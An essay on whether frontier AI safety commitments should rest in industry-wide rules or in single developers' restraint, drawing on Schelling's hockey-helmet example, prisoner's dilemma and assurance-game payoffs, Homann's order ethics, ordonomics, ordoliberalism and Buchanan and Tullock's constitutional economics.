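# Should AI Safety Commitments Sit in the Rules of Competition or in the Conduct of Single Firms?

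## Safety commitments, competition and the prisoner's dilemma

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence, and they compete for customers, staff and capital. Safety takes resources, so a company that takes more care than its rivals may fall behind them. For decades, economists and philosophers have argued, mostly about other industries, over whether a firm in that position can be expected to hold back on its own or whether restraint has to come from rules that bind all the competitors.

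Frontier developers are companies at or near the highest level of AI capability. In late 2026 the term covers Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, which makes Gemini. Most people would add SpaceX, whose AI business Elon Musk leads. Chinese developers are some months behind.

A safety commitment is a developer's stated promise to test, protect, delay or withhold an AI system under given conditions. Anthropic made two such commitments in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), promised outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check the company's safety practices and report incidents. Two months later, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report, Anthropic promised that for 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will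 not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Both are unilateral restraint, meaning caution that one competitor practises whether or not its rivals do.

The most visible sacrifice is time. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its alignment work, which aims to make AI systems behave in line with human values and intentions. No particular incident had forced the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees out of the teams that advance capabilities, and each of them now does less to improve the product.

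Lost revenue is harder to establish. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, though this is the company's own account. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and at other times does not. InfoQ quotes one user who commented on Amodei's post about the training delay, hoping Google would "crush them", and another who complained to OpenAI that its safety measures already went too far. These comments don't measure lost sales, but they do show how sales would be lost, since customers who find a model late or too restricted can switch to a competitor.

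Caution also brings a firm some benefits. Amodei reports that many recruits chose Anthropic because of one or another of its responsible practices. The net disadvantage of caution is therefore uncertain, and its size matters a good deal in deciding whether safety commitments should sit in the rules of competition or in the conduct of single firms.

### Hockey helmets

The best-known illustration of this predicament comes from ice hockey. The economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) begins with a 1969 *Newsweek* report, written shortly after a stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. Players then usually played without helmets. One told the magazine that this was foolish, that he did it because the others did, and that if the league required helmets, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". Another, Don Awrey, had seen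 Green's injury and vowed to wear a helmet from then on, whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that anyone who watched the Bruins on television knew he did not.

A column in the Taipei Times (2005) explains that a player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, or frighten his opponents more, which improves his team's chance of winning at some risk to his own head. If the other side also plays without helmets, neither team gains an advantage, but the players still bear the risk. Because rewards depend on relative performance, individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. In secret ballots, the same players almost always favoured a rule that made helmets compulsory.

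Wearing a helmet or leaving it off is a move that one competitor makes within the existing game, while a helmet requirement is a rule that binds every competitor. Someone can consistently play without a helmet and vote for a rule requiring one. The Taipei Times column concludes that the rules people support may reveal more about what they value than their individual choices do. Steelman's *Thomas Schelling* (2005) quotes Schelling describing this as a case in which "everyone might wish to be compelled" to do what they would not do individually.

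Employees of AI companies have described their situation in nearly these terms. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development across the whole frontier, rather than asking their employers to slow down alone.

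Schelling also noticed that a player who chooses to wear a helmet may look like a coward, but nobody thinks a baseball batter timid for wearing one that his league requires. Voluntary caution in AI attracts a similar suspicion. In response to OpenAI's proposals for industry-wide safety principles, one user quoted by InfoQ wrote that the company wanted everyone to slow down so that its own models would look less bad. A legal duty would leave less room for that suspicion, at least once it was in force.

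The later history of hockey helmets is less tidy than the parable. The National Hockey League made them compulsory for players who entered after 1 June 1979, and let existing players sign a waiver. According to Barry (2019), about 30 per cent of players went without a helmet in the season before the rule. Most had therefore started wearing one without a league requirement, though some had probably just kept the habit from college or junior hockey, where others had decided for them. The holdouts mostly talked about comfort, habit or their hair, and seldom about a competitive edge. The league then dropped the requirement for two seasons, from 1992 to 1994. Of the last ten players without helmets whom Barry lists, one, Greg Smyth, took his off during this period, and he recalled putting it back on after ten games. It seems that once nearly all players wore helmets, few needed a rule to keep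 wearing them.

### Two developers and a fine

Game theorists call the bareheaded players' situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, can each be careful or careless. The first number in each cell shows how well A fares overall, and the second shows how well B fares.

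| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is careless** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 points for being careful and 4 for being careless. If B is careless, A gets 0 for being careful and 1 for being careless. A therefore does one point better by being careless whatever B does. B can reason the same way, so both end up with 1 point when they could have had 3 each by being careful.

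Better information about its rival does not give a developer a reason to be careful. If A believes that B will be careful with probability *q*, care is worth 3*q* to A on average, and carelessness is worth 4*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 3*q* + 1. Carelessness is worth one point more at every value of *q*, so A has a reason to be careless even if it is certain that B will be careful.

The developer that gets the 4 is a free rider because it benefits from the other's restraint without restraining itself. With more than two competitors, a group can still gain from restraint despite free riders. Schelling defined *k* as the size of the smallest group that gains by restraining itself even if everyone else carries on as before. Suppose there are five developers, and each careful one adds 1 to the result of all five but loses 2.5 by being careful. One careful firm alone ends at −1.5. Three careful firms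 end at 0.5 each, which beats the zero they would all get if none were careful, while the two outsiders get 3 each. So *k* is three. The three careful firms have reason to resent the outsiders but still gain by staying together, although each would gain more by leaving the group.

Whether such a partial coalition makes sense for AI depends on the kind of harm. Schelling contrasted lighthouses with whaling. A few shipowners can profit from paying for a lighthouse no matter how many others use it, but restraint by some whalers is pointless if enough others don't hold back. If one careless developer can cause the disaster they all fear, AI is more like whaling, and a rule has to cover nearly every developer.

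If a rule fines careless firms an amount *F* and the authorities detect carelessness with probability *p*, the expected fine is *pF*. Against a careful rival, carelessness is then worth 4 − *pF* and care is worth 3. Against a careless rival, carelessness is worth 1 − *pF* and care is worth 0. In both cases, care is the better choice only if *pF* is greater than 1. A fine of 2 therefore requires a detection rate above one half, and a fine of 10 requires a rate above one in ten. A fine of 1 is too small even if every offender is caught.

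If the fine is large enough, both developers take care, neither pays the fine, and each gets 3 instead of 1. If we ignore the cost of inspections and the occasional mistaken penalty, both would vote for the rule, like the hockey players in the secret ballot.

The fine would stop working under either of two changes. First, the payoff for being careless alone could rise from 4 to 12, as it might if the winner of the race took most of the market. A firm would then gain 9 by being careless against a careful rival, so a fine of 2 would not deter it, however good the inspectors were. Second, the fine could apply only to A, because B is in another country. A would then take care and B would not, giving A 0 and B 4. A would be worse off than with no rule, and B would get its best result. The argument therefore concerns industry-wide rules, by which economists mean laws, contracts or agreed standards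 that bind all or nearly all the relevant competitors.

### When trust is enough

The 4 in the table without the fine could instead be 2.5, perhaps because the careless developer loses recruits and customers, or because its executives fear what an unsafe system could do to them.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **A is careless** | 2.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

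A still prefers carelessness if B is careless, by 1 to 0, but now prefers care if B is careful, by 3 to 2.5. This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to. Joint care is stable without fines, because neither side gains by becoming careless alone. Unfortunately, joint carelessness is stable too. As Schelling put it, people can get trapped, each waiting for the others to switch and nobody willing to go first. Communication alone may free them, because once everyone expects the good choice, nobody has a reason to make the bad one.

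The trust has to be fairly strong, though. If A thinks its rival will be careful with probability *q*, A's expected payoff is 3*q* from being careful and 2.5*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*), or 1.5*q* + 1, from being careless. Care is better only if *q* exceeds two thirds. A developer that gives its rival even odds of being careful will therefore be careless itself, even though it would do better if both were careful.

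In an assurance game, a weak rule can make up the difference. With the same fine of 2 and inspectors who catch only one offender in eight, the expected penalty is 0.25, and the trust A needs falls from two thirds to one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same fine does not change A's better choice, since carelessness stays 0.75 ahead. The two games therefore call for different institutions as well as different amounts of optimism. If every frontier developer let in evaluators, as Anthropic has, the evaluators' reports might be nearly sufficient in an assurance game, because they would give each firm grounds to believe that the others were being careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, the reports would provide the chance of detection, *p*, but someone else would still have to provide the fine, *F*.

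### Which game the developers are in

Developers' behavior in the race does not settle whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, in which each firm prefers to be careful if its rivals are. A firm that expects careless rivals will be careless in both games. To tell the games apart, we would need to see how a developer acts when it is confident that its rivals will be careful, and developers have seldom had grounds for that confidence.

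Much writing on AI risk describes a situation like the one in the first table. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review, explains that one company's cut in safety testing puts pressure on the others to follow, until all of them invest less in safety than they would like and their positions in the race have changed little. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this picture. Advocates of a race to build AGI, meaning AI about as capable as humans across the board, assume that the competing powers face a prisoner's dilemma. The paper argues that they overestimate the prize and underestimate the danger, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, the 4 in the table is too high. A gloomier possibility is that both developers might prefer joint carelessness to joint care, which game theorists call Deadlock. A single round has this ordering in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe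 Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Neither developer would then vote for the rule, and any demand for it would have to come from the public, whose losses the table omits.

The events of September 2026 can be read in more than one way. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday. If the labs are playing an assurance game, such declarations could help them slow down together. Yet *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) pointed out that the leading firms could in theory have slowed at any time, and that their proposals relied on mutual collaboration and to some extent on government. Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators immediately and unilaterally, but left limits on the pace of progress to coordination among companies, some forms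 of which would need government support.

Schools of thought differ over how to respond to these payoffs. Order ethics, founded by the German philosopher and economist Karl Homann, holds that under competition morality must be secured mainly in the rules, since a firm cannot be asked to accept the payoff of 0 repeatedly. Constitutional economics, begun by James Buchanan and others, studies how people choose the rules they will later act under, including how rivals might agree on the fine. Amodei and others who want firms to lead by example hope to lower the payoff of 4 by making responsible conduct attractive to staff and customers, in what he calls a race to the top. Peter Ulrich and other critics of what he called economism deny that a table of payoffs can settle what a firm ought to do, or that its entries are facts of nature. Some people distrust industry-wide rules because competitors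 allowed to agree on safety may also agree on prices, the firms under a rule may end up writing it, or a rival abroad may ignore it.

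## Order ethics and the claim that morality belongs in the rules

In 1905 the German sociologist Max Weber described the capitalist economy as an immense cosmos into which each person is born and which nobody can change alone. He wrote that a manufacturer who keeps acting against the market's norms will be driven out of business as surely as a worker who cannot adapt to them will lose his job. *Wettbewerb und Moral* ("Competition and Morality"; Homann, 1990) built the central argument of order ethics on this passage. Competition and morality seem at first to conflict. Philosophers and theologians ask people to put others' interests before their own, at least in some situations, but economists can show that a firm that keeps doing this under competition will go out of business.

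Homann's argument concerns caution that still costs a firm money after all its benefits are counted. He deliberately sets aside measures that people first demanded on moral grounds and that later proved profitable, such as workplace protection and a cooperative style of management. If a developer's caution attracts enough recruits and customers to cover its cost, he does not object to it, because there is no conflict to resolve. But he does not rely on this happening, since nothing guarantees that the more scrupulous managers will also be the abler ones, always and in the long run.

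The economist Goetz Briefs used the term *Grenzmoral*, or marginal morality, for the lowest standard in a market, towards which competition pulls every firm. A firm that drops a costly standard can undercut its competitors, which must then drop it too or lose business. Any of them can then lower its standards further, so the common standard keeps falling, usually to the legal minimum. It falls below that minimum where inspectors seldom catch offenders or courts seldom punish them.

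Homann himself points out that this argument is about a model. He grants that trust and honourable merchants slow the decline in moral standards in real markets, but insists that they do not prevent it in the long run. He offers no evidence for that, and the hockey players are weak evidence against it, since most of them wore helmets before the league required it. But playing without a helmet probably gave a player only a small advantage, and marginal morality should have the strongest effect where carelessness gives the largest advantage, as it would in a race whose winner takes most of the market.

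One could give up one side of the conflict. Karl Marx concluded that a humane economy must do without competition. Friedrich Hayek kept competition and rejected the "social" part of the social market economy because he thought efficient markets would benefit everyone in time. Other writers look for a compromise in which people may be selfish, but not too selfish. Homann attributes a newer version of this compromise to the philosopher Peter Koslowski. In this version, large companies with few rivals earn enough to afford higher standards, and they should set a good example so that marginal morality stops declining. Homann replies that morality would then survive only where competition is weak, and that anyone who wanted moral firms would end up defending the profits of oligopolies. His reply applies to frontier AI developers because there are only a few of them. If Anthropic can delay a model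 only because just two or three companies could overtake it, we should expect it to delay less as more companies catch up.

### The framework as the place of morality

Homann's own solution starts from the economist Joseph Schumpeter's distinction between the social purpose of an activity and the motives of the people who do it. Bakers bake for money, and as a result other people have bread. Adam Smith, who made the example famous, did not think self-interest produces such results automatically. These results depend on a framework, in German the *Rahmenordnung*, which includes the constitution, the laws, property rights, liability and taxes. Homann concludes that this framework is the systematic place of morality in a market economy. If a town wants cleaner air, Homann would have it change what every factory owner must pay for smoke, rather than ask one owner to install a filter.

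A government could also keep the market and intervene whenever a particular result offends people. Homann thinks this would do more harm than good. A single exception to a rule nearly always improves the case at hand, but exceptions add up until nobody can rely on the rule, and then firms stop making long-term investments. He regards this as a conflict within morality, not between morality and economics, because he defends competition on the moral ground that it gives everyone a better chance of living as they choose. Competition hurts identifiable people, such as the staff of a firm that fails, while its benefits are spread thinly over everyone. Homann thinks society may ask these people to bear the harm, provided that they have a safety net and that the same groups do not lose every time.

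Later order ethicists have condensed the case for rules into three claims, drawing on the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan's distinction between rules and actions. First, only a change in the rules can change the situation of all participants at once. Second, only rules can carry sanctions, and only sanctions have a lasting effect on incentives. Third, competition becomes productive only if people build ethical ideas into incentive-compatible rules, which make the desired conduct serve each participant's self-interest. Each firm can then choose its moves without weighing the morality of every one.

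The fine in the game with two developers illustrates the claim about changing everyone's situation at once, since it makes carelessness less attractive to both of them. The claim about sanctions is too strong as stated, because customers, employees and rivals can also punish a firm, and can keep doing so for years. Order ethicists count informal social norms as rules, which makes the claim easier to defend but also weaker. If a custom among four developers is a rule, someone can agree that morality belongs in the rules and still deny that it belongs in the law.

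### A public good that no firm can supply

A public good is something that nobody can withhold from others once it exists. Homann's examples are the legal order, security and the environment, and he argues that a morally sound framework for competition is also one. A firm that breaks the rules of competition by joining a cartel can sell its own products at high prices while still buying its supplies cheaply, because its suppliers compete. Every firm would like to be in that position, but if they all try, the order collapses. One firm can therefore start to destroy an order that no single firm could create or maintain. Brennan and Buchanan compare this to Gresham's law that bad money drives out good.

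Homann identifies this situation with the prisoner's dilemma, and stresses that each party's result depends on what the others do and that the parties do not communicate. A single firm contributes almost nothing to the moral level of the economy, and if it goes on contributing alone, it will be driven out of the market like Weber's manufacturer. People therefore have to make the framework together, mostly through politics, and usually with some authority that can punish offenders. Homann reads Thomas Hobbes, the philosopher of the war of all against all, as an optimist because Hobbes believed that people can build such an order.

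Governments also put firms into a prisoner's dilemma on purpose. Sellers would all earn more if they agreed to keep prices high, and cartel offices exist to stop them from doing so. The same structure that ruins public goods makes markets useful to customers. AI developers are in both situations at once, because their users gain if developers cannot agree to keep prices high but may lose if they cannot agree to keep tests thorough.

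The argument fits frontier AI rather badly in one respect. Homann pictures an anonymous society of millions, in which one actor's contribution makes no noticeable difference and hardly anyone can talk to the others. Frontier AI is developed by a handful of companies whose chief executives answer one another in public within hours, and one firm's caution may be a sizeable share of the industry's total. These firms can also watch one another and respond, which millions of actors cannot, although talking does not remove the temptation to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Weber's point about elimination therefore applies to AI more readily than the point about negligible contributions.

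### What a firm still owes

Homann argues that individual morality remains indispensable under order ethics, though it requires different things from what most business ethicists recommend. He was answering a reading he expected, since people could easily conclude that order ethics approves of any company that stays within the law.

Even in the pure model, a firm may not exploit the outsider's position by forming cartels or seeking subsidies. It must compete by the rules but may compete hard. It must also publicly declare that it wants a better order and will observe it, provided only that others are ready to do the same, a condition Homann takes from Hobbes. It must also work for that order politically, through parties and associations.

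The declaration amounts to a competitor-contingent commitment, a promise that takes effect only if rivals behave in a stated way. A firm that expects its rivals to refuse can make this promise without expecting to have to keep it. The political work is a better test because it takes money and time and leaves evidence. The AI executives who endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 made the declaration that Homann asks for. Whether they also did the political work depends on what their companies then asked legislators to do.

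Real markets fall short of the model, and Homann holds that exactly where the market and its framework fail, single firms must act morally themselves as a stopgap. One such case is a gap in the law. Legislators may have overlooked a problem, or new technology may have created one that nobody could have regulated in advance, and the law often lags years or decades behind. His most topical example in 1990 was genetic engineering. Today it would surely be AI, and a developer in such a gap cannot excuse its conduct by pointing out that no rule forbids it.

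Firms must also control themselves when enforcement is weak because detecting or punishing offenders costs too much. Self-control saves everyone the expense of monitoring, but Homann warns against expecting too much of it. When misconduct is very profitable, nobody can require a firm to resist indefinitely. Duties also return when a country has no adequate framework of rules, or when the rules do not bind foreign competitors. In all these cases, the firm must do what it can short of economic ruin.

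That leaves many measures that cost a firm a good deal without ruining it, such as the six-week delay Anthropic announced for its next model. Weber's manufacturer goes under because he defies the market persistently, which a single delay does not do. On a strict reading, a frontier developer therefore has considerable duties under the theory as long as the law has gaps. The exception for ruin would cover most of what matters only if a few weeks decided who wins the whole race, and a developer has an obvious interest in believing that they do.

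### The plant in Brazil

In Homann's best example, a company is bidding against rivals from other countries to build a production plant in Brazil. It could include equipment that protects the environment, but its price would then be too high to compete. Homann thinks that nobody can require the company to submit that bid, and that it may offer the plant without the equipment as long as it also presses the government to require the equipment of every bidder, in this tender or in future ones.

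The distinction between rules and moves is most uncomfortable here, because the company builds the dirty plant while it campaigns for clean ones. In the company's defence, refusing would not have made the air cleaner, because a competitor would have built the same plant without campaigning. Similarly, an AI developer might leave out a costly safeguard when training a model because its rivals leave it out, while asking the government to require it of all developers.

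The AI version is harder to accept for two reasons. First, the Brazilian tender will be repeated, so a late rule still helps with the next plant, but if the harm from an unsafe AI system could be irreversible, a rule adopted afterwards would be too late to help. Second, a bidder that stays out doesn't change the number of plants, whereas a frontier developer may be adding a danger that would otherwise have come later or not at all. Homann's permission rests on the assumption that somebody else would do the same thing at about the same time. This may be true for a company that trails the leader by a few weeks, but it is less plausible for the leader.

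### A cheap first step

Homann also asks firms to experiment. Where it does not cost too much, a firm should take a morally motivated first step despite the competition and see how its rivals respond. If they follow, it may be asked to go further in the next round. If they exploit the step, it should return to its old strategy at once, because delay could encourage a decline towards ever lower standards. Game theorists call this strategy tit-for-tat. Homann thinks it can give rise to an industry's customs and the ethics of some professions without formal agreement, though he notes that researchers dispute how much it can achieve.

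Much depends on how "cheap" the first step is, as the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma show. Suppose A takes care for one round while B stays careless. A gets 0 instead of 1, so it loses 1 point. If B then follows, A gets 3 points instead of 1 in each later round, and if B does not, A returns to carelessness and loses nothing more. With five later rounds, A gains on average from taking the first step if the chance that B follows is greater than 1 in 10.

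Suppose instead that A loses 8 points by taking the first step, perhaps because it gives up its lead. A can then expect to gain only if the chance that B follows exceeds 8 in 10. If A loses more than 10 points, it ends up worse off even if B is certain to follow. The required chance also rises when fewer rounds remain. With only one round left, even the step that loses A 1 point is worth taking only if B is more likely than not to follow. Homann's advice therefore suits small measures taken early, such as letting in outside evaluators or publishing test results, much better than a long pause near the end of a race.

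According to Homann, new moral ideas also begin with individuals, and he would let a firm test whether a new way of organising work is viable, with public money or temporary protection if necessary. Pioneers therefore have a role in his theory, as they find out what a rule could require. But all these stopgap duties are meant to bring the content of individual morality into the framework, so that individual morality gradually becomes unnecessary.

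Homann treats separately the case of a manager who must act before anyone can change the rules, such as one deciding whether to dismiss workers who will not find another job for years. He calls this the confessor's perspective. The manager has to answer to his own conscience, and it doesn't help him to hear that the law may be different one day. Homann accepts the manager's question as legitimate but distinguishes it from the question of how a society can bring its economy under moral control. People who treat the two as one tend to recommend substitutes, such as charitable donations, which cost a large company much less than a new competitor would. An engineer who must decide tonight whether a model is safe to release is in the same position as the manager. She has to decide whether or not better laws are coming, and even a good decision leaves open what legislators should require of the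 next company.

### Incomplete contracts and ordonomics

Later order ethicists treated the gaps as more than a list of exceptions, starting from the theory of incomplete contracts. A contract is incomplete if it does not specify exactly what each party owes, or if it is difficult or expensive to find out whether a party has delivered. Employment, insurance and long-term cooperation all rest on such contracts. A cautious partner might prefer not to sign one, since the other side could exploit the gaps. But if the contract promises large gains, both sides have reason to invest in fairness and in a reputation for it. These order ethicists therefore describe ethics as a factor of production, alongside labour and capital. They add that a measure counts as ethical only if it also benefits others.

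Much law is incomplete in the same way, especially across borders. Order ethicists predict that standards will erode quickly when companies from different countries compete without a common legal framework, unless customers reward better standards. They advise companies to form associations, adopt common standards and keep free riding to a minimum. Their main example comes from a study of the petroleum industry by Ingo Pies and colleagues, in which oil companies stopped treating ethics purely as a cost and wrote environmental and social commitments into their management systems. Some also supported a transparency initiative that helps improve government in developing countries. Order ethicists call such arrangements second-best and concede that rules proposed by companies may weaken public institutions by giving states less reason to reform.

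Reputation disciplines a firm mainly when the people its misconduct would harm also decide whether to deal with it. A hospital buying an AI system cannot write a contract that covers every error it fears, so it has good reason to pay more for a developer it trusts. But it has little reason to pay more for a developer that takes greater care to keep its models from helping strangers build weapons. Reputation is therefore likely to protect customers better than it protects everyone else.

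Pies has developed this line of thought into what he calls ordonomics. In *The interplay of incentives and ideas* (2025), he presents it as a theory of how societies learn, with three levels: following rules, setting rules and finding rules. In hockey, players follow the rules, the league sets them, and a public argument about helmets is a way of finding a rule. Pies wants to use the constraints of competition for moral ends instead of lamenting them.

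Ordonomics gives companies a larger role than Homann's essay does. A firm can bind itself, by making a promise that it would be worse off for breaking, or it can seek a collective commitment that also binds its competitors. Binding itself helps a firm when customers hesitate because they fear exploitation. But if rivals gain from whatever the firm gives up, binding itself alone only worsens its position, and the competitors have to bind themselves together. Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators may reassure its customers and staff, but it does not make up for any time the company loses to OpenAI or Google.

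In *Beyond moral education*, Pies and Lange (2025) argue that the old division of labour, in which politicians set the rules and businesses follow them, is eroding, and that obeying the law no longer secures a company's acceptance by society. They say managers need to know how to design institutions and clarify public debates. In a blog post based on the paper, they write that education should turn people into better managers rather than better people. On this view, a chief executive who publishes proposals for regulating AI is doing part of the job. This view suits chief executives, and it makes the quality of the resulting rules depend heavily on whether their companies gain from good rules.

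### When a rule has losers

Order ethicists accept that dependence because they expect good rules to benefit everyone. They observe that modern societies no longer share enough values to settle disputes by appealing to them, so they rely on mutual advantage and consider a rule justified if each person has reason to consent to it. This works in positive-sum games, where cooperation increases the total benefit. They acknowledge that their theory is not made for zero-sum games, where one side can gain only what another loses. Such games require appeals for sharing and sacrifice, and order ethicists doubt that these appeals work.

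A rule that increases the total payoff can still leave one party worse off. Suppose developer A is ahead and would get 5 points in an unregulated race, while B would get 1. Under a safety rule, each would get 4. The total rises from 6 to 8, but A loses a point and will oppose the rule. B gains 3 points, so it could give A between 1 and 3 of them in return for A's consent. The hockey league secured consent in a similar way when it let existing players sign a waiver. If the race is for a fixed prize of 6 points, no such bargain is possible, because any gain for B is an equal loss for A.

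How far order ethics applies to AI safety thus depends partly on what the developers believe. If they believe that a disaster would kill them too, they can all see a rule that prevents it as a clear mutual gain. A developer that thinks the danger is small and the prize enormous sees the race as close to zero-sum. The public would gain from the rule in both cases. Order ethicists count every citizen's interests when they ask whether people could consent to a rule, so a bargain that suits only the developers would not pass their test. But a rule can be justified by this test and still lack the votes to override a developer that refuses.

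### Order ethicists and ordoliberals on AI

Hedfeld's *Artificial Intelligence as a Socio-Economic Dilemma* is the most direct application of ordonomics to AI. He argues that most writers on AI ethics list principles such as fairness and transparency without asking what would make it rational for companies to follow them. His method is to diagnose the incentives, assign responsibility to the right level, and then design a rule that makes it in companies' interest to cooperate. To persuade people to accept the rule, he recommends what Pies calls outbidding arguments, which show each party that it would get more of what it already wants.

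Hedfeld applies the method to four dilemmas. Companies that automate to cut costs may together displace middle-income jobs. Developers keep their models secret, but regulators and citizens need to understand them. Employers and lenders optimise their decisions on old data and reproduce its biases. Schools gain from personalised teaching, but pupils may lose some independence. His remedies include retraining, audit rights, standard documentation for models and data, and oral examinations alongside written work that students produce with AI. None of the four dilemmas involves developers racing to release systems before they are safe.

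Not all of them are dilemmas in the sense that the theory requires, either. In Homann's model, the competitors themselves would vote for the rule, because each suffers from what the others do. But when banks save money with biased credit models, the people harmed are rejected applicants, not competing banks. Hedfeld does suggest that if all firms automate, they could erode the demand and trust on which their markets depend. That would be a real dilemma among firms, but he does not estimate the effect.

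Hedfeld is similarly confident about the European Union's AI Act, which imposes duties on AI systems according to their risk. He writes that it makes ethical performance a competitive advantage. That would be true only if the expected penalty for carelessness exceeded what a firm gains by it, and he offers figures for neither. He calls the paper conceptual and asks others to study how such mechanisms work in practice. The paper translates AI ethics into the vocabulary of ordonomics and adds some sensible proposals, most of which other people had already made without using ordonomics.

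Ordoliberals also emphasise rules but fear private power more. Their school, which the economist Walter Eucken and two jurists founded in Freiburg, helped shape Germany's economic order after the Second World War. Eucken wanted the state to set and enforce the rules of competition but otherwise not intervene, since every case-by-case intervention gives lobbyists another chance to seek favours. In *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0*, Wörsdörfer (2023) applies this programme to AI. He observes that companies and governments have produced dozens of largely similar ethical guidelines. In one review of 36 prominent documents, 81 per cent mentioned safety and security. But most of the guidelines are vague, nobody monitors or enforces them, and a company that dislikes one country's requirements can move its work to another. He counts the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body supported by Anthropic,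 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, among the non-binding arrangements.

Wörsdörfer calls for binding law with stronger oversight, including a thorough revision of the AI Act, which was then still a proposal. One would expect this from Briefs's marginal morality, but Wörsdörfer also ties AI regulation to competition policy, on the ground that the largest technology companies have too much power over consumers and smaller firms. This brings out a disagreement within the tradition. Pies and Lange want managers to help design the rules, whereas an ordoliberal state is supposed to stand above special interests and fend them off. A developer that drafts its own safety law is exactly the kind of special interest Eucken wanted to keep out of lawmaking.

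Competition policy that keeps AI companies smaller could help or harm frontier safety. Smaller companies would have less influence over legislators, which would probably lead to a stricter rule. But regulators would have more companies to inspect, and each company would have a smaller lead over its rivals and so less time for caution. If a single careless developer can cause a disaster, each additional developer also makes one more likely.

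## Constitutional economics and how competitors come to accept binding rules

A developer can want a safety rule and still intend to break it. Viktor Vanberg, an economist who often wrote with James Buchanan, distinguishes a person's constitutional interest in living under a rule from a compliance interest in obeying it. The hockey players had a constitutional interest in a helmet rule but saw no reason to wear a helmet without one. Constitutional economists ask how rivals in this position could agree on a rule and what would keep them to it. AI developers face a harder task than the players, who already belonged to a league that could decide for them.

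### How many have to agree

*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the central chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), starts from two costs that each member of a group faces in group decisions. External costs are what a member expects to lose when other people act, or decide for the group, against that member's interests. Decision-making costs are the time and effort it takes to reach agreement. As more members have to agree, external costs fall, and they reach zero under unanimity because nobody will consent to being harmed. Decision-making costs rise, slowly at first and then steeply.

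Holdouts cause the steep rise. If any three of five members can decide, two of them can turn to someone else when a third asks too much. If all five must agree, the others can't replace anyone, so each member can try to keep the whole gain for itself. Buchanan and Tullock expected the most stubborn members to do best in such talks and many worthwhile agreements to fail.

Suppose five developers are choosing how to set common safety standards, and one of them estimates its costs as follows. The figures are invented.

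| Developers who must agree | External costs | Decision-making costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

This developer would prefer a rule that requires four of the five firms to agree. If it would lose 12 with no common standards, it would also accept three out of five, but it would rather have no standards than let two firms set them or wait for all five. A company can therefore sincerely support common standards while sincerely opposing a particular body that would write them. A simple majority has no special status here, and Buchanan and Tullock saw no general reason why 51 per cent should be much better than 49.

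The bottom row of the table is a concern for an international rule, at least if AI is like whaling and the rule has to cover every developer. A government can impose a rule on a domestic firm that votes against it, but nobody can impose one on both American and Chinese developers. A rule that covers every developer therefore needs at least their governments' consent, and each government can hold out.

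People also ask for more protection when a decision could take away something they already own, and for less when a law is general and can't single anyone out. Buchanan and Tullock's example of the first case is zoning, where a town may need near-consensus among the neighbours before it changes the permitted use of a plot. Banning the release of a model that a company has already paid to train comes close to confiscation, while announcing a testing duty before training starts does not. We should therefore expect early, general rules to need less consent than an order against one company's finished product.

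### When nobody knows who will be ahead

Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choosing a constitution cannot tell whether they will later be on the winning or the losing side. Such a person has no separate interest to promote, so even without being generous he chooses rules that would suit an average participant, as players might before a game begins. To write a rule in his own favour, he would have to predict which issues will come up and how they will turn out, and then persuade everyone else to accept the rule.

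The example in which two developers would get 5 and 1 points in an unregulated race, and 4 each under a safety rule, shows how much uncertainty is needed for both to sign. When the leader was certain of its lead, it wanted compensation for signing. Now suppose a developer thinks it will lead with probability *r*. Without the rule it expects 5*r* + 1 × (1 − *r*), or 1 + 4*r*, so the rule is better for it whenever *r* is below three quarters. A developer that gives itself a 70 per cent chance of leading will therefore sign, and so will a rival that gives itself 30 per cent, without either paying the other. But if each gives itself an 80 per cent chance, both will refuse, although their estimates cannot both be right.

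Leaders and laggards are thus most likely to sign the same rule when leads change hands often and the rule will last a long time. Buchanan's *Law as Public Capital* (1975), a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*, gives another reason why duration matters. Like a lighthouse, a rule takes work to establish and then benefits people for years, so a short-lived rule may not be worth the effort of negotiating. Developers who expect the race to end within a year or two have less to gain from a rule and a clearer idea of who is likely to win. Belief in rapid progress may therefore make a rule both more urgent and harder to agree on.

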